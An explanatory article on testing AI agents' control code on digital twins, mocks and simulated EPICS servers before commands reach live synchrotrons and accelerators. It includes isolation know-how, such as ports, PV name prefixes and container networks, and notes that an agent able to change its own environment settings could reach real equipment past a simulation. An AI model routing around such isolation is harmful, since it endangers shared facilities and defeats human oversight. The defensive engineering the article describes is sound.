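# Testing AI agents' actions on digital twins before they reach live scientific facilities

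## Control systems, AI agents and simulated copies of a facility

Testing an AI agent's actions on a digital twin means running them first on a simulated copy of a machine or laboratory, and passing them to the real equipment only if the outcome is acceptable. The practice matters most where equipment is expensive and many people share it. One example is a synchrotron light source, a particle accelerator that keeps electrons circulating in a ring so that they emit intense X-rays. Beamlines carry the X-rays to stations where visiting scientists measure samples during a short allotment of time, called beamtime. Staff and visitors usually adjust the equipment through a control system rather than by hand. A control system is the software and electronics that people and programs use to read and set a facility's devices. In the last few years, AI agents have begun to use these systems too. An agent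 is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by calling tools or running code it has written.

### From a sentence to a motor

At the 11-BM beamline of the National Synchrotron Light Source II, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, an AI assistant called VISION turns scientists' requests into Python code. Suppose a scientist asks it to move a thin film by 5.8 along the x axis and take a one-second measurement. According to the test cases written for this beamline in *EnvTrace* (van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues, 2025), the code should be `sam.xr(5.8)` for the move and `sam.measure(1)` for the measurement. The "r" marks a relative move, which starts from the sample's current position.

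Both functions belong to the beamline's own scripts, which build on Bluesky, a Python framework that many beamlines use to run experiments and collect data. Bluesky communicates with the devices through EPICS, the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System, which Los Alamos and Argonne national laboratories developed together in the early 1990s for large accelerators. The *Conceptual Design Report of Super Tau-Charm Facility* (2025), a plan for a Chinese particle collider, compares the main control systems and chooses EPICS as among the most mature and widely adopted.

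EPICS represents a facility as a long list of named values called process variables, or PVs. Each PV stands for one aspect of a device, such as a temperature, an electric current or a motor position. Server processes called input/output controllers, or IOCs, publish the PVs on the network and connect them to the hardware. According to the EPICS documentation, a client program broadcasts the name of the PV it needs, and the IOC that holds that PV replies. The client can then read the value, write a new one, or subscribe to changes.

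At 11-BM, the move sets the PV `XF:11BMB-ES{Chm:Smpl-Ax:X}Mtr` to a new position. The measurement writes 1.0 to the detector's exposure-time PV and then 1 to a PV whose name ends in `Acquire`, which returns to 0 a second later.

One translation remains, from the number in the PV to the turning of a motor. EPICS's *Motor Record and related software* documents the standard component for this job. It keeps two coordinate systems, "user" coordinates for people and programs and "dial" coordinates closer to the mechanism, and relates them by

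user position = dial position × direction + offset,

where the direction is +1 or −1. It then converts the dial position into motor steps. If a stepper motor takes 200 steps per revolution and each revolution advances the stage by 1 mm, one step is 0.005 mm and a move of 5.8 mm takes 1,160 steps. While the motor turns, the record reads back its position, and it sets a flag when the motion is complete.

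An agent can also start this chain by calling ready-made tools instead of writing code. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that do this at the Advanced Photon Source, the synchrotron at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The agents find and call tools through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol. On beamlines with a standard Bluesky set-up, a tool server passes the request to the Bluesky Queue Server, which runs measurement procedures one at a time and communicates with EPICS on the agent's behalf.

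The tool server at the 26-ID nanoprobe uses the beamline's own control protocol. In one session there, a user asked the agent for a fine scan around the centre of an interface visible in overview images. The agent fitted a straight line to the interface, calculated the coordinates of its centre and issued a single scan call with them.

When an agent calls a ready-made tool, it supplies only the arguments, because programmers have already fixed the sequence of low-level steps. If the agent generates code instead, it may combine those steps in a new way each time, so tests need to cover the sequence as well as the numbers.

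### What a wrong command can cost

Van der Vleuten and colleagues write that an error in instrument control can cause severe damage to equipment and the loss of experiment time. Even a small error can waste time. If the agent at 26-ID had misjudged where the interface lay, it would have used beamtime to scan the wrong part of the device, with every motor still within its permitted range. An error in controlling the accelerator can disrupt more experiments, because every beamline depends on the same electron beam.

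Mistakes of this kind can look harmless in the code. One of the EnvTrace test cases asks for a map scan over a rectangle 0.3 mm wide and 0.6 mm high. The reference solution moves the sample to absolute positions with `sam.xabs(x)` and `sam.yabs(y)`. Athene-v2, an open-weight language model, wrote the same two loops with the relative versions, `sam.xr(x)` and `sam.yr(y)`, which differ by only a few letters but add each move to the last. Starting from the origin, the stage would finish 1.8 mm away in x and 3.6 mm away in y, six times as far as the request allowed in each direction, and most of the exposures would fall outside the area of interest.

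EnvTrace uses the example of a motor sent to +10 instead of −10 to show a weakness in automatic scores that grade code by its textual similarity to a correct answer. The one-character difference hardly lowers such a score. A human reviewer is more likely to notice the sign, but may be unable to tell from the code which sign is right. The line under review doesn't show two settings in the motor record that affect what it does. If the first, the direction field, is −1 and there is no offset, a user position of +10 is a dial position of −10. The second is a calibration switch with two modes. In one, writing a new position moves the motor. In the other, the same write leaves the motor still but redefines its current position, which also shifts the user-coordinate travel limits.

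Names can mislead as well. In the recorded changes from the map scan, the moves that the scientist calls "y" go to a PV labelled Z. Short code can also hide what it does. A single-line Bluesky scan in the EnvTrace tests caused 94 PV changes, and a reviewer who approves that line is trusting procedures written elsewhere. Review also tends to happen under pressure. The EnvTrace paper reports that scientists' own first drafts often contain typos and syntax errors, particularly during stressful beamtime sessions. The paper does not measure how many errors reviewers miss, so the case against relying on reading alone rests on these mechanisms.

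### Staging a physical machine

When the effects of code are hard to foresee, software engineers routinely test changes in a staging environment, a copy of the production system, before releasing them. A dry run is one execution of the proposed actions in that copy. Van der Vleuten and colleagues call this a "pre-flight check", a term from aviation.

Accelerator laboratories already test ordinary software on simulated machines. The Linac Coherent Light Source, an X-ray laser at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California, uses a simulated accelerator for nightly tests of the software that connects Badger, an optimisation program, to the real machine. *Expanding LUME to Support Virtual Accelerators and Digital Twins* (Roussel, Miskovich and colleagues, 2026) describes these tests, which can run even when the real accelerator is unavailable.

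EPICS makes it fairly easy to substitute a simulation at the level of the interface. An IOC can be connected to a simulation instead of a motor, and a client program reads the PV in the same way. The hardware behind the interface is harder to copy. A company can copy its website by installing the same programs on a second server, and the copy will behave much like the original because both consist of software. A beamline's scripts and Bluesky configuration can be duplicated like that, but its motors, heaters and electron beam have to be modeled. The value of a dry run then depends on the model's fidelity, meaning how closely its response matches the real system's in the respects that matter for the test.

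The simulated copy must also start from the machine's current state. A relative move of 5.8 may be safe from one position and unsafe from another, so a dry run that begins from default settings can give the wrong result even if its model of the motor is perfect. To avoid this, VISION loads the most recent PV values from the beamline's archive into its simulator. Larger machines have more values to copy. The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California, exposes more than 230,000 PVs, and the Advanced Photon Source's accelerator exposes a few million channels. The machine's state can also change after the dry run, for example if an operator moves a motor before the real run.

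Engineers can usually roll back a bad software release, but they cannot roll back a collision or a damaged detector. A script that fails partway through can also be hard to undo. In another EnvTrace test, the model Qwen2.5-Coder wrote a correct move followed by a call to `sam.aligned()`, a function that does not exist. On a live beamline, the sample would already have moved when the script failed, and somebody would have to work out what state the instrument was in.

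A staging environment can give a false pass by accepting a harmful or wrong action, or a false alarm by rejecting an acceptable one. For instance, a simulator that does not model heat flow could pass a heating sequence that the real sample stage cannot follow. False alarms waste time and frustrate people, who may start to ignore them if they come too often. A false pass is generally worse because the action goes on to the hardware with a passing test result.

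### Virtual accelerators, shadows and twins

Researchers use several names for simulated copies, often inconsistently. Roussel and colleagues, who develop the modelling package LUME, acknowledge this and give working definitions.

A simulator here is a model that computes behaviour from physics, for example by tracking particles through magnetic fields. A surrogate model is a fast approximation, often a neural network, fitted to a simulator's results or to measurements. Researchers build a virtual accelerator around either kind of model. It typically offers the same control interface, variable names and units as the real machine, but it has no connection to live hardware.

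The LUME paper defines a digital twin as a specialised virtual accelerator that is kept synchronised with a particular machine by live measurements and sends information back to it. Engineers often call a model that receives live data but returns nothing a digital shadow. The LUME definitions are not fully consistent, because a virtual accelerator must be "fully decoupled from live hardware", and a model that takes in live measurements can hardly be that. The intended distinction is that a virtual accelerator can represent the machine in some typical or designed condition, while a twin has to represent it as it is now or was very recently.

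Other groups define digital twins differently. Berkeley Lab describes a digital twin as a physics-based model that stays in sync with its physical counterpart, and compares it to a satellite-navigation map rather than a paper one. That description requires synchronisation but not a return flow of information. At SLAC, twins of accelerator subsystems run alongside the real ones on live data and help operators decide what to adjust (Tseng, 2025, *SLAC researchers wrangle particle beams with digital doppelgängers*). It is unclear under the strict definition whether advice to an operator counts as information sent "back to the machine".

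The loosest uses of "digital twin" also cover software that lacks synchronisation with the facility, or lacks the physics. *Controlling a digital twin of the CEBAF injector from EPICS* (2026) applies the term to a beam-optics simulation controlled by EPICS running on a laptop or a Raspberry Pi, which is closer to a virtual accelerator in LUME's sense. Van der Vleuten and colleagues use "control-logic digital twin" for software that reproduces 11-BM's PVs and stores each motor's position, but does not generate detector images or model how a sample heats up. They list simulated optics and X-ray data among the things still needed for a "full digital twin". "Control-logic simulation" is a plainer name for software that reproduces device names, commands and states with little or no physics.

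Whether a dry run can be trusted depends much more on the copy's state and the physics it models than on whether the copy is a twin or a shadow. A shadow lacks the twin's return flow of data to the machine, but it can test a proposed command just as well if it matches the machine's present state. A simulation of the control logic alone can reveal that an agent wrote a relative move where it needed an absolute one, but it cannot predict how a new magnet setting will affect the beam. A statement that an agent's code "passed on the digital twin" could refer to a test of the control logic alone or to one that also models the physics.

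### Agents in service and the protections around them

Several facilities now use AI agents for more than demonstrations. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (2025) presents the Accelerator Assistant, at the Advanced Light Source, as the first multi-agent system based on language models to enter service at a production synchrotron. From one written request, it can find the relevant process variables (PVs), retrieve archived data, write and run scripts, and analyse the results. The Advanced Photon Source has agents on individual beamlines and, through a platform called Osprey, on the accelerator itself, where they mostly read and analyse data. At beamline 11-BM, VISION lets users review, edit and simulate the code it generates.

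All of these agents operate on equipment that has its own protections. An interlock is a hardware or low-level software mechanism that blocks a dangerous state regardless of what command is sent, for example by preventing a shutter from opening. Motors have limit switches at the ends of their travel and usually software limits as well. *Galil default parameters*, a guide to configuring one make of motor controller, recommends setting the software limits slightly before the switches, so that the motor normally stops before it reaches them.

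Du and colleagues advise facilities to treat an agent as a fallible operator and to enforce such limits outside the AI model, in firmware or the control layer where possible. Instructions in a prompt are not enough, because the model may misapply them. Machine-protection systems and human operators keep final authority over every command, whether or not the command passed simulation.

These protections have a narrower purpose than a dry run. They keep the equipment within safe limits but can't check whether an action is what the scientist wanted. If a motor can travel 20 mm either way from zero, its limits permit a move to −10 mm even when the scientist intended +10 mm.

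## How a simulation takes the place of the real control system

An EPICS script connects to whichever server answers for a PV's name. Engineers can therefore substitute a simulated IOC, which takes its values from a program instead of hardware, without changing the script. For beamline 11-BM, van der Vleuten and colleagues run simulated IOCs in Docker containers, which package a program with the software it needs and isolate it from the rest of the computer. The test session loads the same Python functions that scientists use in live experiments.

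A simulation can also replace only part of the real system. *EPICS simulation tools for control system development* describes how engineers could switch a single data channel between hardware and simulated values, or connect a complete accelerator simulation in place of the machine.

Environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to each program, determine which servers a script can find. According to EPICS's *Configuration*, they include a list of network addresses to search and a port number, 5064 by default. A script that searches on port 8064 will find a simulated IOC listening there and miss the real IOCs on 5064. Switching from the simulation to the real machine can be as simple as starting the same script with different settings, which also makes it easy to run the script on the wrong system.

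### One magnet write, from command to readback

The simulated injector at Jefferson Lab in Virginia represents the first part of the laboratory's electron accelerator, CEBAF, with a few dozen magnets and beam monitors. In one test in *Controlling a digital twin of the CEBAF injector from EPICS*, a steering magnet deflects the beam sideways by 1 milliradian, or about 0.06 degrees.

The user first writes the number 1 to the magnet's PV, `DT:MBH2I00H:BDL`, with EPICS's command-line tool `caput`. The simulated IOC's database record for this PV points to an entry in a protocol file that specifies the text to send when the value changes. The IOC then sends the line `MBH2I00H.BDL 1` to port 8000, where a Matlab program is listening. The format resembles SCPI, a standard command language for laboratory instruments, so the IOC can communicate with the simulation much as it would with a power supply.

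The Matlab program splits the line at the space into two words, a name and a new setting. A single word would be a request for a value. The program finds the magnet in a table with one row for each beamline component and replaces the deflection angle in that row. It then recalculates the beam's path with transfer matrices, which convert a particle's position and angle at the start of a component into those at the end.

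Meanwhile, the user watches `DT:IPM2I00A:XPOS`, the horizontal reading of a beam position monitor further along. The IOC requests this value from the Matlab program and publishes the reply. In the test, the reading changed by 0.36 mm. Over a stretch without other magnets, the displacement is

Δx = θ × L,

where θ is the deflection angle in radians and L is the distance travelled. An angle of 0.001 radians and a displacement of 0.36 mm give a distance of 0.36 m, which agrees with the spacing of the magnet and the monitor.

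The simulation does not yet convert units. It treats the number in the magnet's PV as an angle in milliradians, and its developers plan to let it accept the magnet's excitation in microtesla-metres (field strength multiplied by length) instead. That conversion depends on the beam's momentum:

θ ≈ 0.3 × BL / p,

with θ in milliradians, the excitation BL in microtesla-metres and the momentum p in MeV/c. At 1 MeV/c, an excitation of 1 microtesla-metre deflects the beam by 0.3 milliradians. If a script wrote 1 and meant microtesla-metres, the current version would deflect the simulated beam more than three times too far. The write would succeed, because 1 is a perfectly good number in either unit.

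### Settings that depend on each other

On many machines, operators set a magnet's current in amperes, while a physics model needs its focusing strength. A "middle layer" between scripts and the control system can convert between the two. *Controls Abstraction Towards Accelerator Physics* (King, Brynes and colleagues, 2025) describes one called CATAP, which runs at LCLS and at CLARA, a test accelerator at Daresbury Laboratory in England. In CATAP, each device has a configuration file. The example file for a quadrupole, a magnet that focuses the beam, has separate entries for current and strength, gives the strength's unit as 1/m², and sets a tolerance for the difference between the requested value and the value read back.

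Brynes, King and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, use CATAP in a twin of CLARA to convert magnet currents into strengths for the simulation. They generate the simulated IOCs automatically from a description of the accelerator, but these IOCs do not yet link related PVs. On the real control system, setting a new current may also update the PV for the magnet's strength, whereas in the simulated one the strength PV keeps its old value. A correct script that sets the current and then checks the strength could therefore fail the dry run, and a faulty script that assumes the strength PV won't change could pass.

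Developers can build more of the hardware's behaviour into the simulated IOC. SLAC did this with an earlier simulator, Simulacrum. Gibbs, Colocho and colleagues presented it in 2019 in *A Model-Based Simulator for the LCLS Accelerator*. When a program writes to one of Simulacrum's PVs, an attached function can send a command to the beam model and use the result to update other PVs. For klystrons, which supply the microwave power that accelerates the beam, Simulacrum reproduces about 70 interlocks and the PVs for resetting them. For some other devices, it only provides PVs with fixed values. A dry run using one of those PVs can confirm that the name exists but not that the command has the right effect.

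A simulation's timing can differ from the real machine's too. Diamond Light Source, the British synchrotron, has a virtual accelerator called Virtac with more than 4,000 PVs, many of them designed to be identical to the real machine's. According to Diamond Light Source's *Overview*, writing to a magnet-current PV updates a description of the storage ring and then a physics model of the electron's orbit. With the default settings, the model can recalculate the present ring at most about twice a second, so a script that changes a magnet and immediately reads the beam position may get the old position. Virtac also leaves out particle injection and the gradual loss of beam, so developers cannot use it to test code that depends on either.

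### LUME's common interface

Each of these simulators needs code to translate between PVs and a physics model, and developers have usually written it for one facility and one model. LUME replaces much of this code with a standard Python interface, a class called `LUMEModel`. Roussel and colleagues require every model to provide three methods (`set`, `get` and `reset`) and a list called `supported_variables`.

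The `set` method assigns new values to one or more variables, such as magnet strengths. It also runs the simulation and updates the model's stored state, as Miskovich, Roussel and colleagues (2026) explain in *LUME Ecosystem Updates*. `get` then reads results by name, for instance a beam position or a screen image. `reset` restores a baseline state so that settings from one dry run do not carry over to another.

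A single call to `set` can change several magnets at once, and the model goes directly from the old configuration to the new one. Real magnets may reach their new values at different times, so the beam may pass through them at intermediate combinations of values. A test that groups the changes can miss a harmful combination even if it predicts the result of the final configuration correctly.

`supported_variables` is a dictionary of everything a program can read or change through the interface. For each variable, it records the unit, the data type, the dimensions and whether programs may write to it. LUME uses these definitions to check inputs when a program calls `set` and the simulator's outputs when it calls `get`. If an agent tries to overwrite a beam position reading, or supplies an array where the model expects a single number, `set` can reject the request before the simulation runs.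 These checks mostly concern the form of the data, so they can miss a magnet strength with the wrong sign. That error would show up only in the simulated beam, if at all.

A companion package, lume-pva, connects the model to EPICS. It reads `supported_variables` and creates a PV for each entry, with the corresponding unit, data type and write permission. A developer who adds a variable to the model doesn't also have to add it to an IOC's configuration. The Jefferson Lab project also generates its EPICS files from a description of the beamline, but a user must then copy them into place and compile the IOC.

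PVs can be created automatically only for variables that the model supports. King and colleagues describe an LCLS quadrupole that may have tens of PVs, all with names beginning `QUAD:L1B:0385`, including ones for switching the magnet on and off. A beam model may need only the magnet's strength. But if an agent's script checks the power supply before changing the magnet, the simulation also needs a PV for the power supply, even though the beam calculation doesn't use it. Facilities also have to write code that matches PV names to the simulator's parameters. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that this code takes work to maintain and makes models harder to move between facilities.

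A detailed simulation may also take much longer than a client expects to wait for a reply. lume-pva handles PV requests and simulation runs in separate threads, so the IOC can keep serving reads and collecting writes while the simulation calculates the beam. The Jefferson Lab simulation uses a single loop, which recalculates the optics and redraws its plots before reading the next command. That is adequate for a small injector and one user, but a slow model would hold up every request. With separate threads, a PV may still contain the previous result during a calculation, so a test script has to wait for the new one.

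LUME models also work directly from Python, without EPICS. The same Python interface can run different simulators, including several in sequence for different parts of an accelerator. Users can also bypass `set` and `get` and call the simulator's own functions. This is convenient for research, but the real machine has no such functions, so a dry run of control code should go through the PVs.

### Nightly tests at LCLS

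A LUME model takes the place of the accelerator in the nightly tests of Badger, the optimisation program. Badger communicates with LCLS through an "environment", a Python class that changes PVs and takes measurements. An automated workflow creates an instance of this class, connects it through EPICS to the LCLS virtual accelerator and produces a test report.

The tests check for regressions, which are faults that a change introduces into something that used to work. A new release might, for example, use an outdated PV name or expect a measurement in the wrong format. The virtual accelerator can expose such a fault overnight, before an operator encounters it during a shift. Roussel and colleagues do not report how many faults the tests have caught. Passing the tests does not show that the settings Badger chooses will improve the real beam.

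Simulacrum also supported tests of the LCLS software that straightens the electron beam's path through the undulators, the rows of magnets that make the beam emit X-rays. Gibbs and colleagues describe how developers can put known misalignments into the simulated undulators, run the unmodified software and compare its corrections with the errors they introduced. This more demanding test checks the program's calculations as well as its use of the interface.

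The nightly test schedule suits Badger's environment, which changes only when a programmer edits it. Agents may write new code for every request, so a similar test would have to run each time. SLAC does not yet routinely connect its models to agents. In July 2026, Miskovich and colleagues listed linking the models to Osprey, the agent platform, among their next steps.

### A proposed framework for many facilities

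LUME and the Jefferson Lab simulation currently use EPICS, and other control systems would need their own connections. *Twinac* (Miceli, Pathak and Sauers, 2025) proposes a framework from Fermilab that would not depend on a particular accelerator, simulator or control system. Researchers would use one software suite to assemble a virtual accelerator from a library of component models, a second to match it to measurements and a third to operate it alongside the real machine.

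The operations suite would include a module that tries several settings on the virtual accelerator and selects some to apply to the real one. Another module would measure how closely the virtual accelerator matches the real one. Together, these modules come closer to a complete staging process than the Jefferson Lab simulation, which is mainly used for training and software development. However, the 2025 paper is a design proposal. Miceli and colleagues had not yet chosen programming languages and reported no trials on an accelerator. LUME is less ambitious as a staging tool, but its interface is already in regular use at LCLS.

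### When a test command reaches the machine

A simulation that uses the real PV names is useful because existing code works with it unchanged. For the same reason, a mistake in the network settings can send a test command to the real machine, where it can change the current in a magnet. The script may show no sign of the mistake.

Adding the simulator's address to EPICS's search list isn't enough to keep searches from reaching real IOCs, because by default EPICS also broadcasts them on every local network the computer is connected to. Unless the user turns off the automatic list or changes the port, a real IOC may receive the search and reply. EPICS also has two network protocols, and a setting that isolates the older one, Channel Access, does not isolate the newer one, PV Access. *PVA Network Configuration* explains that PV Access has its own address list and search port.

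According to the instructions for SLAC's *Linac Simulation Server*, users must run a set-up script before accessing any PVs. Otherwise, they may unexpectedly reach real IOCs on SLAC's development or production networks, depending on how SLAC's gateways are configured. Users can check the connection with the EPICS command `cainfo`, which shows which computer and port are serving a PV. For the simulation, this should be the user's own machine, for example `localhost:10512`.

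The opposite confusion can also occur, when control-room software connects to a simulated PV and displays its value as a real measurement. This worried the developers of CLARA's first virtual accelerator. It ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that staff could download to their own PCs, and its PVs were direct copies of CLARA's. Clarke, Cox and colleagues reported in *CLARA Virtual Accelerator* (2017) that the copies stayed hidden while the virtual machine could communicate only with its host PC. Once it could use the PC's network card, the simulated PVs became visible outside, whatever settings the developers tried in the virtual-machine software.

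They responded with three safeguards. They configured the simulated IOCs to ignore requests from CLARA's control network and moved these IOCs to port numbers above 6000. They also put `VM_` at the start of every simulated PV's name, in case the other two measures failed.

### Name prefixes and isolated containers

The later twin by Brynes and colleagues keeps this last safeguard by using the prefix `VM-`. No real IOC has a PV named `VM-` followed by a magnet's name, so a write to that name fails if it accidentally goes out on the control network. Jefferson Lab's `DT:` prefix has the same benefit. Prefixes can also keep simulations separate. For a workshop in February 2026, SOLEIL's *Virtual accelerator environments* (2026) offered a simulation of the BESSY II synchrotron that added each user's name to its PV names, so that participants on one network would not control each other's copies.

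The drawback is that the code tested in the dry run differs slightly from the code that will run on the machine, because a person or program has to remove the prefix after the test. At Jefferson Lab, the simulation's PV names also have a colon where CEBAF's normal names have a full stop. With a middle layer such as CATAP, the script can refer to a magnet by an alias while the PV names stay in configuration files, so only those files need to change. This is harder when an agent writes PV names directly into its code, because automatic find-and-replace may miss a name that the code assembles while running, for instance by joining `QUAD:L1B:` to a number. If a name is missed when the prefixes are added before the dry run, and the code can reach the real network, the unprefixed command can go to the machine.

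Roussel and colleagues describe the alternative of keeping the real names and running the virtual accelerator and its EPICS communication inside an isolated container. The agent's code can then move from the dry run to the real machine unchanged. Safety now depends on the container's network connections, which a container does not necessarily restrict. The commands in Diamond Light Source's *Using the Virtac* start the simulation's container with `--network=host`, so it shares the host computer's network. Diamond keeps the simulation separate by using ports 8064 and 8065 instead of the defaults.

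Port numbers are a reasonable safeguard for a careful user but a weak one for an agent that can run its own code, because it can also change environment variables. A stronger barrier has to be outside the agent's control. The facility can run the test container without a network route to the machine, and recent versions of EPICS also let real IOCs ignore searches from a listed test computer. Complete isolation is harder if the twin needs live measurements. LUME allows a simulation to start from a saved snapshot of the machine, which staff could copy into the container before the dry run. If the twin must update continuously, its connection should carry measurements from the machine but block write commands to it.

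For code written by agents, real PV names inside an isolated network work better if the facility can enforce the isolation, because the code doesn't have to be edited after it passes. A prefix is more practical for people who run simulations on laptops and move between networks. Either way, the test system can run SLAC's `cainfo` check automatically and abort startup if any PV it looks up is on a computer outside the simulation.

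## Fast simulations that track commands but not physics

A staging environment can be useful without any model of physics. Many mistakes in an agent's control code, such as a call to a nonexistent function, show up as soon as the code runs against something that replies like the facility. A control-logic simulation provides those replies and little else, so it is much easier to build than a model of an electron beam. The mistakes it can catch depend on how much information it has about the facility. The most basic version accepts any command. A better one has a list of valid names and limits, and the most useful ones also track what each command has changed.

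### A mock that answers any request

A mock is a stand-in that gives plausible replies without representing a particular machine. Osprey, the agent platform used at several US accelerator facilities, includes one for developers. Hellert notes in *Osprey* (2026) that developers have few opportunities to try agents on a production machine and face high risks when they do.

Osprey's agents communicate with the control system through a "connector", a piece of Python code with functions such as `read_channel` and `write_channel`. According to Osprey's *Add a Connector*, a developer can switch from the mock to the real machine by changing `type: mock` to `type: epics` in a configuration file, without changing the agent's code. The mock replaces the Python functions, so calls to it never go out on the network. A script that bypasses the connector and calls EPICS directly would also bypass the mock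 and could reach a real magnet.

The first example in the documentation reads a channel called `ANY:MADE:UP:NAME` and gets a number back. The source code of Osprey's mock shows that it looks for familiar words in the channel's name and picks a typical value. A name containing "current" starts at 150 amperes, or at 500 milliamperes if it also contains "beam". A name containing "pressure" gives a billionth of a torr, and a name with no familiar word gives 100. The mock waits 10 milliseconds before each reply and adds random noise of about 1%.

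If the developer has enabled writes, the mock stores each new value and returns it, with noise, on later reads. If the channel name contains `:SP` ("setpoint"), the mock also copies the value to the matching `:RB` ("readback") channel with a small offset. An agent can therefore set a magnet, read the result and report success. This is a reasonable test of whether the agent calls its tools in the right format and can handle the replies.

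The mock can't test whether the agent has chosen the right channel, because it treats every name as valid. One example in the documentation writes 100 to `BEAM:CURRENT`. The mock would accept this, although the beam current in a storage ring is normally a measurement that can't be set directly.

The mock can also cause false alarms. Osprey has an optional check that reads a channel back after a write and compares the two values, with a default tolerance of 0.1%. The standard deviation of the mock's default noise is ten times that tolerance, so a correct write would pass only about 8% of the time. Osprey's default check can instead miss bad writes, because it waits for the control system to confirm the write, and the mock always confirms.

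Engineers use similar stand-ins elsewhere. ros2_control's *Mock Components* copy a robot's commands straight into its reported state, so developers can test the connections between programs without the robot. *Record simulation* describes a mode in EPICS itself that bypasses a PV's hardware and links the setpoint directly to the readback.

### Valid names, limits and delays

The mock is much more useful with a list of channels and their limits. In Osprey, this list can give each channel a minimum, a maximum and a largest permitted step, and can mark it as read-only. The documentation's example allows a motor to move between −100 and 100 in steps of at most 2, so a single write that takes it from 0 to 50 would fail even though 50 is within the range. Osprey can also block writes to any channel missing from the list, which catches most invented names. The mock does not apply the list to reads,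 so an agent that reads an invented channel still gets a plausible number and may use it in a later calculation.

Testing a script on the mock reveals a broken limit earlier but adds no new protection, because Osprey applies the same limits before a write to real hardware. On the live machine, a script whose tenth write breaks a limit has already made nine changes by the time it stops. Osprey can also require a person to approve code before it writes to the control system (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025).

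Checks like these take very little time. *IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) built mocks of factory equipment for three industrial communication protocols and used them to test the software that connects AI assistants to the equipment. One protocol, Modbus, stores numbers in 16-bit registers that hold values from 0 to 65,535. If software discarded the extra bits of a larger number, a request for 70,000 would become 4,464. The connecting software checks the range first and, if the number doesn't fit, returns an error that an assistant can read.

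In normal operation, the median response time ranged from 1.4 milliseconds for Modbus to 7.3 milliseconds for the slowest protocol. The full benchmark had 870 runs and 2,820 tool calls. The software returned a usable error in all 210 runs with deliberately faulty requests. Xavier and colleagues ran everything on one computer and used fixed sequences of commands instead of a language model, so they measured speed and error handling, but not how often an agent would choose the wrong command.

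Osprey can also generate a simulated IOC from a facility's channel database. An invented channel name then gets no reply, as on the real network, and the test can include scripts that call EPICS directly. The example configuration puts this IOC on port 5064, the usual port for real IOCs, so it needs to be isolated, like any simulation that uses real PV names.

Developers can add simple behaviour to the generated IOC in layers. Osprey's *Soft IOC Custom Backends* gives an example in which the readback approaches the setpoint gradually. At each time step Δt, the IOC calculates

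new readback = old readback + (setpoint − old readback) × (1 − e^(−Δt/τ)),

where τ sets the speed of the response. With τ = 2 seconds, a magnet on its way from 100 to 150 amperes reads about 132 amperes after 2 seconds and needs about 9 seconds to come within half an ampere of its target. A script that reads the current immediately after changing it will get a value close to the old one, and the developer can find out whether the agent's code waits. A single write would not be enough for this test. In the example code, the readback jumps straight to the first value that a script writes, and the delay appears only from the second write onwards.

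Another example imitates a broken feedback system by making one readback drift regardless of the setpoint. This lets developers see how an agent reacts to a fault they could not safely create on the real machine. In both examples, a programmer chooses the delay or the drift, so unless the numbers come from measurements, the simulated magnet may settle much faster or slower than the real one.

### The simulator at beamline 11-BM

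Van der Vleuten and colleagues built EnvTrace's simulator to represent one beamline, with that beamline's own Python functions and PV names. A program enters the agent's code into an interactive Python session, much as a scientist would type it, while EPICS's `camonitor` tool records changes to the PVs. EnvTrace judges the code from this record.

Some errors never reach the simulated devices. When Qwen2.5-Coder invented the function `sam.aligned()`, Python stopped the script because the session had loaded no function with that name. For this kind of error, it matters most that the session contains the beamline's real scripts.

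Other errors are visible only because the simulated motors keep their positions between commands. In the simulator, two relative moves of 5.8 from the origin leave the sample at 11.6, as they should. In a mock that confirmed each move without storing the result, a relative move would look the same as an absolute one. Athene-v2's mistake in the map scan is visible in the simulator's recorded positions.

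Simulating a heating stage takes slightly more than storing a number. Suppose a scientist wants to heat a sample to 200 °C and take a measurement every 20 °C. One correct program sets the target to 200 °C, then runs a loop that takes a measurement each time the temperature passes a multiple of 20. If the simulated temperature never changed, the loop would never end, so the simulation has to report a rising temperature. The rise is not thermodynamically precise, so a dry run can check the order of the measurements but not whether the real stage would overshoot 200 °C.

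The beamline's scripts also refer to equipment that is irrelevant to most tests. If no server responded for those PVs, the scripts could stop with an error before they reached the part under test. Van der Vleuten and colleagues send these non-essential commands to a "black hole" IOC, which stands in for the missing servers without modelling a device, so the developers need to model only the motors, the heating stage and the detector.

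The disadvantage is that a command to an ignored device can succeed whatever it contains. If a shutter were among the ignored devices, code that closed it before the measurement would still pass the test. Developers therefore have to review which devices are essential whenever agents start using the simulator for a new kind of experiment.

The simulated detector accepts an exposure time and a command to start, but it does not produce an image. For the map scan, a dry run can confirm that the code takes 12 exposures in the right places, but not whether the sample is in the beam or the images are overexposed. It is also a poor test of code that uses each image to choose the next move, as an automatic alignment routine might.

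Simulated exposures take as long as real ones, so EnvTrace can check the timing of the code. An hour-long series of measurements would therefore take about an hour to test, unless somebody shortened the waits.

### VERID's record of liquids, tips and lids

In a robotic biology laboratory, the relevant state includes the positions of the robots and the contents of hundreds of small wells. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a Google system that tracks this state and tests an agent's commands against it. The laboratory in the paper has a Hamilton liquid-handling robot, a small robotic arm and a plate reader, which measures how strongly the liquid in each well absorbs light. The agent ran on a preview version of Google's Gemini 4 Argon model.

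VERID stores the laboratory as a tree of objects. A plate contains wells, for example, and each well has a shape, a volume of liquid and a liquid height. The record persists from one program to the next, and the agent can query it to find out how much liquid is in well C3 or which pipette tips are unused.

The agent submits its work in "command blocks", short programs that each cover one stage of an experiment, such as a series of dilutions. VERID copies the current record and runs the block on the copy, updating volumes, tips, positions and elapsed time after each operation. Suppose well C3 holds 120 microlitres and a block removes 50 microlitres three times. The first two operations leave 20 microlitres, and the third fails because the pipette would draw air. A fixed list of limits would allow all three operations, because 50 microlitres is an acceptable amount for the pipette.

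Delley and colleagues call this a discrete accounting system. It can skip an incubation by advancing the clock, so a dry run can be shorter than the experiment. They don't report run times in seconds. If the block passes, the agent can send it to the hardware, but VERID first repeats the check against the live record in case something has changed since the dry run.

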